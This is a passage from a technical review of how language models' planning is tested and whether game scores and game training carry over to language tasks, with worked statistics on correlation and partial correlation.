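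In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Lawsen had a stronger objection to another puzzle, River Crossing. Actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a three-person boat, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted models' answers to these puzzles as failures. They later removed the impossible puzzles and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

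Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested River Crossing using only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat but had trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry every other pair across, which takes 197 crossings. A solution's length is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

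Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a precise estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Both sides may be right, since the models could write the method as a program but could not reliably carry out the steps themselves. That would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help.

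An evaluator who wants to know what a user can achieve should accept the program, since the user can run it. To test whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided, the evaluator has to ask for the moves. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar contrast in circuit problems. Two frontier models failed as the problems got deeper, but letting them run code greatly reduced the decline in performance.

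The claim of a fundamental barrier at a few hundred moves now looks doubtful. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5, without using any tools, wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for operating a lift. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is reliable at that length, but the plan is far longer than the Hanoi solutions that the models of early 2025 failed to produce.

### Adding a checker or a vote

A checker can grade a model's plans and also help the model improve them. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not make correct plans by themselves but could help with planning. They proposed a type of scaffold called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and outside programs check it for faults. If a step is invalid, the scaffold sends the model a description of the error, for example that it tried to pick up B while A was on top of it. The model tries again until a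 plan passes or the budget runs out.

This scaffold will not return an invalid plan if the checker and the formal description are correct, but it may return no plan. Extra attempts alone raise the chance of success, as they do in pass@k. Useful feedback could raise it further, but a model that repeats the same mistake would gain little.

A simple checker applies only the rules, which are already in the model's prompt, and does not suggest a strategy. It therefore contributes less skill than a chess scaffold that filters out blunders. But the model no longer has to judge for itself whether an attempt succeeded, so evaluators should also report the score for one unaided attempt.

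Voting can replace the checker if the task divides into small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with over a million moves. Their scaffold made a separate request for each move, discarded answers with signs of trouble such as bad formatting, and sampled until one answer was $k$ votes ahead. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, and all wrong samples give the same answer, the correct move wins with probability

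$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A puzzle with 20 disks needs 1,048,575 moves. With $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The calculation assumes that samples are independent, so these chances are too high if the model tends to make the same mistake in the same position.

Relatively small models without reasoning training were enough. But Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into steps in advance, so their result shows that a scaffold can make execution very reliable, but doesn't show that the models could have devised the plan. The same method would be hard to apply to writing a report or planning a trip, because nobody has specified the steps and each step may have several good answers.

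### The same problem in English

Researchers can test whether planning skill carries over to language by giving models the same problem in PDDL and in English. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that models without special reasoning training did better in English on ordinary Blocksworld but generally did better in PDDL on Mystery Blocksworld, where all their scores were poor. English probably helps when the words describe the situation, but not when they are misleading. An earlier study by Bohnet and others, which *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) cites, found similar performance in both formats when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

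These comparisons cover models from 2024 or earlier, and their prompts are hardly written in ordinary English. A PlanBench prompt in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the permitted actions and restrictions, then specifies which blocks are clear and where they should go. The model reads sentences instead of symbols but doesn't have to work out what the person wants.

Grading answers written in English can also introduce errors. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) either translated the plan back into PDDL for a checker or extracted the answer and compared it with the expected one. A translation error could cause the checker to reject a correct plan.

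*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more familiar tasks: planning trips, arranging meetings with friends in different places, and finding times when several people were free. The prompt included the necessary flights, travel times and calendars. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip problems and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%, but every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities.

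Those scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash had saturated the benchmark, so a scaffold built around PDDL could not improve their scores. The scaffold did help the smaller GPT-5-mini, raising its score from 88% to 93.3% on calendars, from 24% to 53.3% on meetings, and from 2% to 8% on trips. Formal planning methods can therefore help with problems in English, at least when a model still has trouble with those problems.

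NATURAL PLAN is still close to a puzzle, because the prompt states the requirements. A trip problem, for example, specifies how many days to spend in each city and which cities have direct flights. Real requests leave out more of the requirements. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, describes tasks in which a model must turn a travel request into a plan that might include flights, hotels and activities. TravelPlanner (2024) is an early example.

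Newer models still often fail at such tasks. *TREK* (2026) tested 15 agents on complex trips, and the best, running on GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible itinerary only 46.2% of the time. The median was 6.6%. Weak agents failed in every respect, and some of their journeys would not fit into a day. The best agent met the traveller's unstated needs on only 46.3% of applicable tasks, but it passed every other check on at least 86.7%.

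This limits how far success in planning puzzles carries over to language. The best agent could usually satisfy constraints like those in a puzzle, but often missed needs that the traveller had only implied. A formal game can even penalise a model for filling such gaps, as the farming game did. More deliberation brought no measurable improvement on *TREK* either, so giving a model extra time to reason may not help if it has misunderstood the request. But the benchmark's designers had to decide what each request implied, and a real traveller might sometimes disagree with them.

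All of these tests evaluate a plan the model writes down. In 2025, Anthropic looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible rhyme words such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This is direct evidence that a model can prepare for a later word in ordinary writing. But it is little evidence of how well models plan longer tasks, because choosing a rhyme one line ahead is much simpler than arranging a trip.

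## Whether game scores predict scores on language tasks

The models that do best in games might also do best with language, even though good planning in puzzles does not guarantee a good travel plan. Researchers test this by scoring many models on both and comparing the results. If the scores correlate, an evaluator could use a game, which a program can grade, to estimate how well a new model will handle tasks that need human graders. Several studies report some correlation, but stronger models tend to do better at most things, so correlation alone is weak evidence that a game and a language task require the same skill.

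### What a correlation can show

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relation. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses only the models' ranks. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

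Suppose game scores and language scores correlate at 0.80. The game and the language tasks may share a specific skill, such as keeping track of a changing situation. But models with more computing power and better data behind them would probably do better at both even if the tasks had nothing specific in common. Partial correlation estimates how much of the relation remains once we account for a third variable, in this case general ability. If $G$ is the game score, $L$ the language score and $A$ a measure of general ability, it is

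$$r_{GL\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GL} - r_{GA}\,r_{LA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{LA}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, game scores and language-task scores correlate at 0.80. Game scores correlate with general ability at 0.90, and language-task scores correlate with it at 0.85. If general ability were the only link between them, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is only 0.035 below the actual figure. Dividing this difference by √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, gives a partial correlation of about 0.15, the correlation that remains after controlling for general ability. Most of the 0.80 therefore came from general ability.

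Small errors in the inputs can change the partial correlation a lot. With a game–language correlation of 0.85, it would be 0.37, and with 0.75 it would be slightly negative. A noisy measure of general ability also makes the partial correlation too high. If noise lowered that measure's correlations with the game and the language tasks to 0.80 and 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.50.

Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better overall may not care where the correlation comes from. But almost any hard test would work for that purpose, and the game score would be a poor guide to how well a model does on language tasks if it is unusually good or bad at language for its general level.

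### How the choice of models affects the result

A correlation calculated from only a few models is very uncertain. If eight independent models give a correlation of 0.80, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.96. Partial correlations need even more data. With 25 models, the interval around the partial correlation of 0.15 in the invented case would run from −0.27 to 0.52, which is too wide to show whether the game had any specific connection to language.

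These intervals are too narrow if the models are related. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so five versions of one model provide less evidence than five models from different developers. If the versions differ mainly in size, they can also raise the correlation, because larger models tend to do better on both tests.

The correlation between two tests also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Suppose each test score is a model's general ability plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models, the tests correlate at 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80. If the study includes only similar models, with a standard deviation of 5, the correlation falls to 25/(25 + 25) = 0.50. A study that mixes tiny models with the best available ones will therefore tend to report a high correlation,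 which may be little help in choosing between two leading models.

### Board games, video games and dialogue games

*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) tests language models on games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a small version of poker. The models choose each move from a fixed list and can explain their thinking in words. Besides recording results, the test sorts these explanations by key words, with "block" and "prevent", for example, indicating defensive reasoning. Larger models tended to give more varied explanations. This is only weak evidence about reasoning, since a model can write "block" without having chosen its move for that reason. The study also does not compare the explanations with performance on language tasks.

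Video games add images and often require quick reactions. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that people design games to exercise the skills they need in life, so an AI system that could learn any human game as well as a person would have something close to human general intelligence. They had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games, which people then corrected, and compared seven models with 106 human players. The game paused after each second of play while a model chose its next actions. The best model's average score was 8.5% of the human median.

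That average is a geometric mean, in which very low scores count heavily. A model that equalled the median person in half the games and got the minimum score of 1% in the rest would average only 10%. The top six models scored too close together for the study to separate them, so their scores would be hard to use for predicting anything else about them. The argument that games measure general intelligence remains untested against other tasks. Even if mastering every human game requires general intelligence, a score on 100 short casual games may not measure it well.

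In a dialogue game, the moves are language. The clembench collection includes Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words, and Private/Shared, in which a customer answers an agent's questions and must track what the agent already knows. These games resemble conversation much more closely than chess does, so we expect them to predict language ability better.

Even so, a dialogue game can depend on a narrow kind of language use. In the board game Concept, one player picks clues from 118 options and the other guesses a word or phrase. The clues "building" and "metal", together with a blue, white and red flag, might lead to the Eiffel Tower. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) tested seven models on the clues from about 1,100 rounds that people had played in English. The models found 27–35% of the answers within ten guesses, while people had found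 63% within ten guesses and 92% eventually.

The models did worse when they received the clues gradually, as the human players had, and they often repeated guesses already shown to be wrong. Most were limited to ten tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning, and the one reasoning model sometimes ran out of its 1,000 tokens before answering. Better elicitation might therefore raise these scores.

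The rankings also changed between languages. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score in English, 34.7%, but the second-lowest in French, 14.6%. Gevers and Daelemans did not compare the scores with other language tests, but their results make it doubtful that scores on one English word game reflect language ability in general.

### Dialogue games compared with question sets

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, tested eight open models on clembench and on two large sets of questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which contains varied reasoning problems. Instead of correlating games directly with the question sets, they compared both with tests of narrower abilities. Some of the Kendall correlations were:

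| | Logic | Understanding implied meaning | Recognising emotions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| BBH | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Private/Shared | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The question sets ranked models much as the logic test did, whereas Private/Shared ranked them almost exactly as the emotion test did. This suggests that dialogue games measure something the question sets don't. But eight models make only 28 pairs, and two unrelated tests would give a coefficient of at least 0.64 in either direction about 3% of the time. The full comparison sets seven games and question sets against twelve other tests, giving 84 coefficients, so two or three could be that large by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the coefficient of 0.98, but it still comes from only eight models.

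Instruction-following scores correlated with scores on all five games in the full comparison, at 0.62 to 0.76. Clembench scores reflect both how many games a model managed to play and how well it played them, so a model can lose points by breaking the required format. The games may therefore partly measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, which is also useful in conversation but is a different skill from understanding the other player.

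Comparing two models of similar size is more informative about general ability. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B did about equally well on MMLU and BBH but very differently on Private/Shared and two variants of the word game Wordle. Momentè and colleagues conclude that games are better at telling models apart. That may be true, but differences in formatting or verbosity can also separate models, so a wide spread of scores does not by itself show that a test measures conversational ability. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which could change the comparison.

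### Video games and twenty benchmarks

Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between scores in one game, chess, and scores on one programming test. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight models' scores in several video games with their scores on 20 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, language and other subjects. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3. Scores in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, correlated strongly with scores in mathematics and programming. Scores in Ace Attorney, a courtroom story with a lot of text, correlated strongly with scores on a language test.

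The Sokoban result could come from reasoning training. Of the eight models tested with the benchmark's own scaffold, the five reasoning models scored above zero and the other three scored zero. Reasoning models also tend to do well in mathematics and programming, so Sokoban scores might correlate with scores in those subjects even if the tasks share no more specific skill. Without the scaffold, only three of the eight models scored above zero, so the evaluator's choice of set-up partly determines how much variation there is to correlate.

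Some models may have remembered the story of Ace Attorney. Across 11 models, game scores had a correlation of 0.77 with how closely each model could reproduce the game's script. *lmgame-Bench* then replaced the names, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason from the evidence. Among the six models in that test, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62, which is no longer statistically significant. The paper reports that the correlation disappeared, which is too strong, because 0.62 could still reflect a substantial effect of memory.

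*lmgame-Bench* also tried to predict how models rank in each game from their rankings in five subjects: language, physics, vision, mathematics and programming. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.85 for Ace Attorney, but only 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method fits five weights and a constant to eight models and then checks the predictions on the same eight. In an ordinary regression of this size, five unrelated subjects would explain 5/7 of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. *lmgame-Bench* does not allow negative weights, which reduces this overfitting but does not remove it.

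The weights also depend heavily on the chosen subjects. In the original analysis of Tetris, programming (2.22) and mathematics (1.98) had the largest weights. When *lmgame-Bench* replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles, programming fell to 0.46 and mathematics to almost zero, while puzzles had a weight of 6.56. Such results can only suggest which abilities a game might require. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) describes a nearly identical analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

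### Toy games and real images

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that can read both images and text. The models answered 1,000 questions about pictures of toy games and 400 about real photographs, videos and scenes. Both sets covered four abilities: noticing small visual details, spatial reasoning, finding an arrangement that satisfies several constraints, and planning a sequence of actions. The models' overall scores on the two sets had Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.935.

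The models ranged from small open models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.76 among the 16 models that scored below 30% overall and about 0.80 among the other nine. Toy games therefore still separate models of roughly similar strength, but less reliably than the overall correlation suggests. Nine of the 25 models belong to the Qwen family, so the study has fewer than 25 independent observations.

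Differences in elicitation may have raised the correlation. Liu and colleagues mostly used each model's default settings. Turning on thinking mode raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the whole benchmark from 28.3% to 69.8%. If thinking is on by default for some models and off for others, that could raise or lower a model's scores on both games and language tasks.

The published scores also allow a check on whether the games measure the four abilities separately. If they do, games that test spatial reasoning should predict spatial reasoning on real images better than they predict planning. Across the 25 models, the Pearson correlations come out as follows:

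| Game questions | Real images: details | Real images: spatial | Real images: constraints | Real images: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Spatial | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Constraints | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Planning | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The constraint games predict real constraint problems best. But the visual-detail games predict the matching real-image questions worse than they predict any of the other three abilities, and the planning games predict those questions better than the visual-detail games do.

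Planning-game scores correlate strongly with everything in the table, so they can serve as a rough measure of general ability. The partial correlation between game scores and real-image scores, controlling for planning-game scores, is 0.58 for constraints and 0.10 for visual details. Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol, which was far ahead in the constraint games, lowers the 0.58 to 0.50. A single game score is an imperfect control for general ability, so these correlations may be too high. Still, constraint-game scores seem to predict performance on real constraint problems somewhat beyond what general ability explains, while general ability alone could explain the visual-detail results.

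Liu and colleagues also tested whether seeing a solved game helps models answer questions about real images. They gave four models an example from a randomly chosen game, showing only the final answer, before each real-image question. Average accuracy fell by 1.34 points. It rose by 4.89 points on constraint problems but fell by 4.92 on visual details, where all four models did worse. The example often had little to do with the question, so a better-matched one might have helped. Still, the result shows that game scores can predict real-image scores closely even when a game example in the prompt doesn't help.

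These results all concern vision. The real-image questions have short answers that can be checked against a key, and nobody has to judge whether a reply is helpful or work out what a user left unsaid. The correlation of 0.935 is therefore little reason to expect game scores to correlate as strongly with scores on conversation.

### Separating size from specific skills

Researchers can use construct validity, a concept from psychology, to judge what a game score measures. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics test of long, complicated story problems, for example, might mostly measure reading.

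Kearns (2025) examined how to infer abilities from many benchmark scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Social scientists often use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply these to language models, the main "ability" they find tends to be a stand-in for the number of parameters. Computer scientists have instead compressed benchmark scores into a few numbers and used those to predict performance on other tasks. These numbers also tend to reflect model size, and the method fits some of the errors in the original scores as if they were real differences in ability.

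Kearns combines the two approaches by letting size affect abilities and abilities affect scores. In simplified form, if model $i$ has $N_i$ parameters, its level of ability $k$ and its score on test $j$ are

$$\theta_{ik} = a_k + b_k \log N_i + u_{ik}, \qquad y_{ij} = c_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

Here $a_k$ and $c_j$ are constants, $b_k$ is how strongly ability $k$ grows with size, and $w_{jk}$ is how much test $j$ depends on that ability. $u_{ik}$ is how much better or worse model $i$ is at ability $k$ than expected for its size, and $e_{ij}$ is error in the test.

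Suppose two models of the same size have the same average score, but one is better at logic and the other at recalling facts. A method that considers only size predicts the same score for both on a new logic test, while a method that estimates $u_{ik}$ predicts a higher score for the model that is better at logic. Kearns found that the combined approach predicted results on unseen benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models more accurately than the method from computer science. This fits the explanation that separating size from specific abilities preserves useful information about new tasks.

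For games, the question is whether a model that plays better than expected for its size also does better than expected on language tasks. Kearns did not test games. Size is also only a partial measure of general ability, because models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in their training. Many companies don't publish the size of their models, so a study that includes those models would need another control, such as an average score over many varied tests.

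### What a convincing study would need

A convincing study would measure general ability with tests that include neither the games nor the language tasks under study. It would then predict scores on the language tasks in two ways, first from general ability alone and then from general ability and game scores together. If game scores provide information that general ability doesn't, the second set of predictions should have smaller errors.

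The researchers would have to measure those errors on models they had not used to fit either method. They should hold out whole model families, because a method fitted to three Qwen models can easily predict the scores of a fourth. They should also hold out tasks. Otherwise, they could find a game that happens to match one language benchmark and mistake this for a link with language in general. Choosing the games and the main comparison in advance would help prevent them from searching through dozens of coefficients for the highest one.

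How many models a study needs depends on how strong the specific link is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.50, a study needs about 30 independent models, and to detect one of 0.15 it needs about 350. A small study that finds no link therefore hasn't ruled out a modest one.

The language tasks should include advice and open conversation, judged carefully by people, as well as questions with fixed answers. Evaluators should also put comparable effort into eliciting each model's abilities in the games and in the language tasks. If one model loses games because of a bad scaffold, or answers questions with its thinking mode off, the correlation partly reflects the evaluator's choices. None of the studies described here meets all these conditions. Momentè and colleagues and *lmgame-Bench* compared games with language tests, but each used only eight models.

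## Whether training on games improves language tasks

Since 2025, several groups have trained models on games and compared their scores on other tasks before and after. These experiments can show whether training on games improves performance on other tasks, which correlations between game scores and language scores can't. Scores in mathematics and science often rose, even though the games contained no questions in those subjects. It is less clear whether the models learned to reason from the games or began to use abilities they already had.

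### How self-play training works

Much of this work builds on *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used self-play, meaning that a model plays against a copy of itself and learns from who wins. The model played three games in text:

- **Tic-tac-toe.**
- **Kuhn Poker,** a tiny form of poker with three cards. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and either player can then bet one more chip.
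- **Simple Negotiation,** in which two players trade resources that each of them values differently.

A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The same model plays both sides, with an instruction specifying which player it is. Before each move, the model writes out its reasoning, which nobody grades. If a player wins, training makes everything it wrote during the game more likely, and if it loses, less likely. The opponent improves at the same rate as the model, so the games stay difficult.

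One side of a game can have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. Training on raw results would then reinforce mediocre moves by the favoured side. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of results, $b_{G,p}$, for each game $G$ and role $p$. After a game with result $R$, they update this baseline and subtract it from the result:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b_{G,p}$$

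The advantage, $A$, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages what the player wrote. Suppose the first player's average is 0.4. A win raises the average to 0.43 and gives an advantage of 0.57. A loss lowers it to 0.33 and gives an advantage of −1.33, so an unexpected loss changes the model more than an expected win.

When Liu and colleagues trained without these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Any benefit to other tasks from training on games therefore seems to depend on the model continuing to write out its reasoning.

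### Results on eight tests

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on six sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). They also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games by the larger Qwen3-32B. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Before game training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
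|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on Kuhn Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, a gain of 9.4 points, compared with 10.5 points from all three games. A player in a round of Kuhn Poker can face only twelve decisions (three possible cards at each of four points in the betting). There is very little to learn in such a game, so the size of the gain needs an explanation.

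### Whether the games taught reasoning or drew it out

One explanation is that even a tiny game can teach general methods, such as working through cases or comparing expected gains. Another is that the base model could already use these methods, but not reliably, and self-play made it reason carefully and finish with a usable answer.

The results on MMLU-Pro favour elicitation. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 47.2% to 57.7% after training only on Kuhn Poker, which contains no facts about academic subjects. The model must have already had the knowledge behind the extra correct answers, although better calculation may also have helped, since many academic questions require it.

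The differences between models also suggest that the games mostly elicited existing abilities. The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on written reasoning, gained 1.4. Being built on Qwen doesn't explain the larger gains, because the base model Octothinker is not a Qwen model and the DeepSeek model is built on one. Earlier training had probably already elicited much of what the games could in the Llama and DeepSeek models. Llama's low score left plenty of room for improvement, so a generally useful new skill should have helped it more, unless the model was too weak to learn the skill.

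The clearest sign comes from games the models had not practised. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, a dice game about when to stop rolling. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%, the same as an instruction-tuned model without game training. Tic-tac-toe involves no dice, so the base model had probably struggled to make valid moves in a conversation. It had also done worse than random play in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. Averaged over six games, the instruction-tuned model won 57.6% and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%, so game training helped about as much as ordinary instruction training.

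However, learning the answer format does not explain all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen models worked examples that showed the format, but gave the trained models none. The trained 4B model still scored 9.5 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 11.3 points higher on MMLU-Pro. The gains also depended on the opponent. Training against a player that moved at random did not improve the model, while training against a fixed model improved it at first, before the gains levelled off.

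Liu and colleagues favour the view that the model learned reasoning patterns in the games. They had GPT-4.1 look for these patterns in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. In those from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. The patterns became more common during training, but this would also happen if the model were making more use of methods it had already learned from textbooks, and mathematics problems often call for case analysis anyway.

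Self-play probably made the base models use methods they already had much more consistently, and may have improved those methods somewhat. Sampling the base models many times on each question, as Yue and colleagues did in the dispute over reinforcement learning, would help show how much of the trained models' ability is new.

### Rewarding abstract reasoning

If useful habits carry over from games, it might help to reinforce those habits directly. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games but had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning as well. One grade, $\varphi$, runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game ("King beats Queen") to 1 for abstract reasoning such as listing cases. Another, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. They combine these with the game's advantage:

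$$A_{\text{mod}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

If a win has an advantage of 0.6 and the grades are 1 and 0.5, the new advantage is 0.7. If both grades are 0, the new advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the win. Oddly, the formula also penalizes a loss much more when the reasoning is abstract than when it is narrow. If a loss has an advantage of −1.4, the new advantage is −1.3 for fully abstract reasoning with a $\psi$ of 0.5, but 0 for reasoning tied entirely to the game with a $\psi$ of 0.

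Qwen3-4B-Base improved on several tests after this training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of thirty. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by about 10 points to 77.9%, which is evidence that the effect extends beyond mathematics.

The same study casts doubt on the size of the original effect. Feng and colleagues reran self-play without the extra grades, using the official code, and their model scored 45% on AMC-23, another mathematics competition, compared with 50% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues, averaging 32 attempts at each question, had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. Small differences on a short competition test could be chance. But the rerun also scored about 71% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, where the original model had scored 78.2%. That difference is harder to put down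 to chance, so the benefit probably varies with the training run or how the model is tested.

### Comparing games with other training material

A fairer test of whether games are especially useful for training is to train the same model on something else and compare the results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *GAMESMITH*, using a much larger collection of games. They had a language model write new two-player games within fixed templates, and rejected any game that gave different results when a second model implemented it from the same written rules. Together with the three original games, this produced 29 families of games.

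Qwen3-32B then played these games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. For comparison, other copies learned from the same teacher's play in the three original games or from its solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems. Each set had about the same number of tokens, except for a set that kept the moves from the larger collection but removed the reasoning. The averages on 13 tests, in percent, were:

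| Model | Before | Moves without reasoning | Non-game problems | Three original games | 29 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points from the larger collection of games and 15.3 from ordinary problems. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, and games were only one source of that reasoning. For Mistral, ordinary problems worked much better, and the original games slightly lowered the score. Li and colleagues point out that games are more practical because nobody has to write answer keys and a program can supply new games indefinitely.

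Scores fell far below the starting point when the training material left out the reasoning, so practice at answering in the right format is not enough to produce the gains. But this control also trained the models to answer without thinking, so it doesn't show how well they would have done if they had learned the format and kept reasoning in their own way.

The variety of games mattered more than the number of game records. With the number of records held fixed, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1% with 4 game families to 63.5% with 23. When Li and colleagues used all 29 families, the average reached 62.3% after about 1,000 records and barely rose with more. This early plateau fits elicitation better than gradual teaching, though a model can also learn a simple habit quickly.

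Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.1 points higher in mathematics after training on the larger collection than after training on the three original games, but slightly lower on logical and spatial tests. Li and colleagues suggest that the new betting and negotiation games helped because players have to add up hands and inventories. Training without those games would test this explanation directly.

Self-play after imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5% to 64.9% and the other models by 0.3 to 2.8 points. Li and colleagues seem to have reported the best of several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each self-play run, which would make small gains look larger. In this study, self-play mostly added a little to the gains from imitation, whereas in the original experiment it clearly outperformed imitation.

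### Learning to work out hidden rules

Most of these games state their rules in the prompt. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESS*, studied puzzles in which a model has to discover the rules by trial and error. The model submits a path across a grid, and if the path breaks a hidden rule, the program rejects it and highlights the offending cells. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 such games, rewarding it for each level solved and penalizing it slightly for each call to the model. They then tested it on games that combined the trained rules in new ways and on games with entirely new rules.

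Scores rose on both kinds of game. On 17 private games with rules absent from the training, the model's score for solving the first five levels efficiently rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. These improvements can't come from memorising solutions to the training games, but they are small in absolute terms, and the same training did not improve the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

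Ning and colleagues turned reasoning off for this comparison. In a separate evaluation with reasoning at its highest setting, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 on the private games and solved 112 levels. The settings differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but training seems to have recovered much of what the model could already do with reasoning on.

Training also may not have made the model better at discovering rules in particular. On eight other games, telling the untrained model the rules raised its score from 8.0 to 10.1, while general advice of the same length raised it to 9.1. The model's main difficulty was therefore using the rules, and training may have helped mostly with that.

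The evidence from outside the puzzles is more encouraging. Ning and colleagues ran the original and trained models with thinking switched on and compared them on four tests:

| Test | What the model does | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Works out and decrypts unfamiliar ciphers | 4.8 |
| WILT | Chooses experiments to narrow down a hidden rule | 2.3 |
| PhysGym | Discovers physical laws through experiments | 3.4 |
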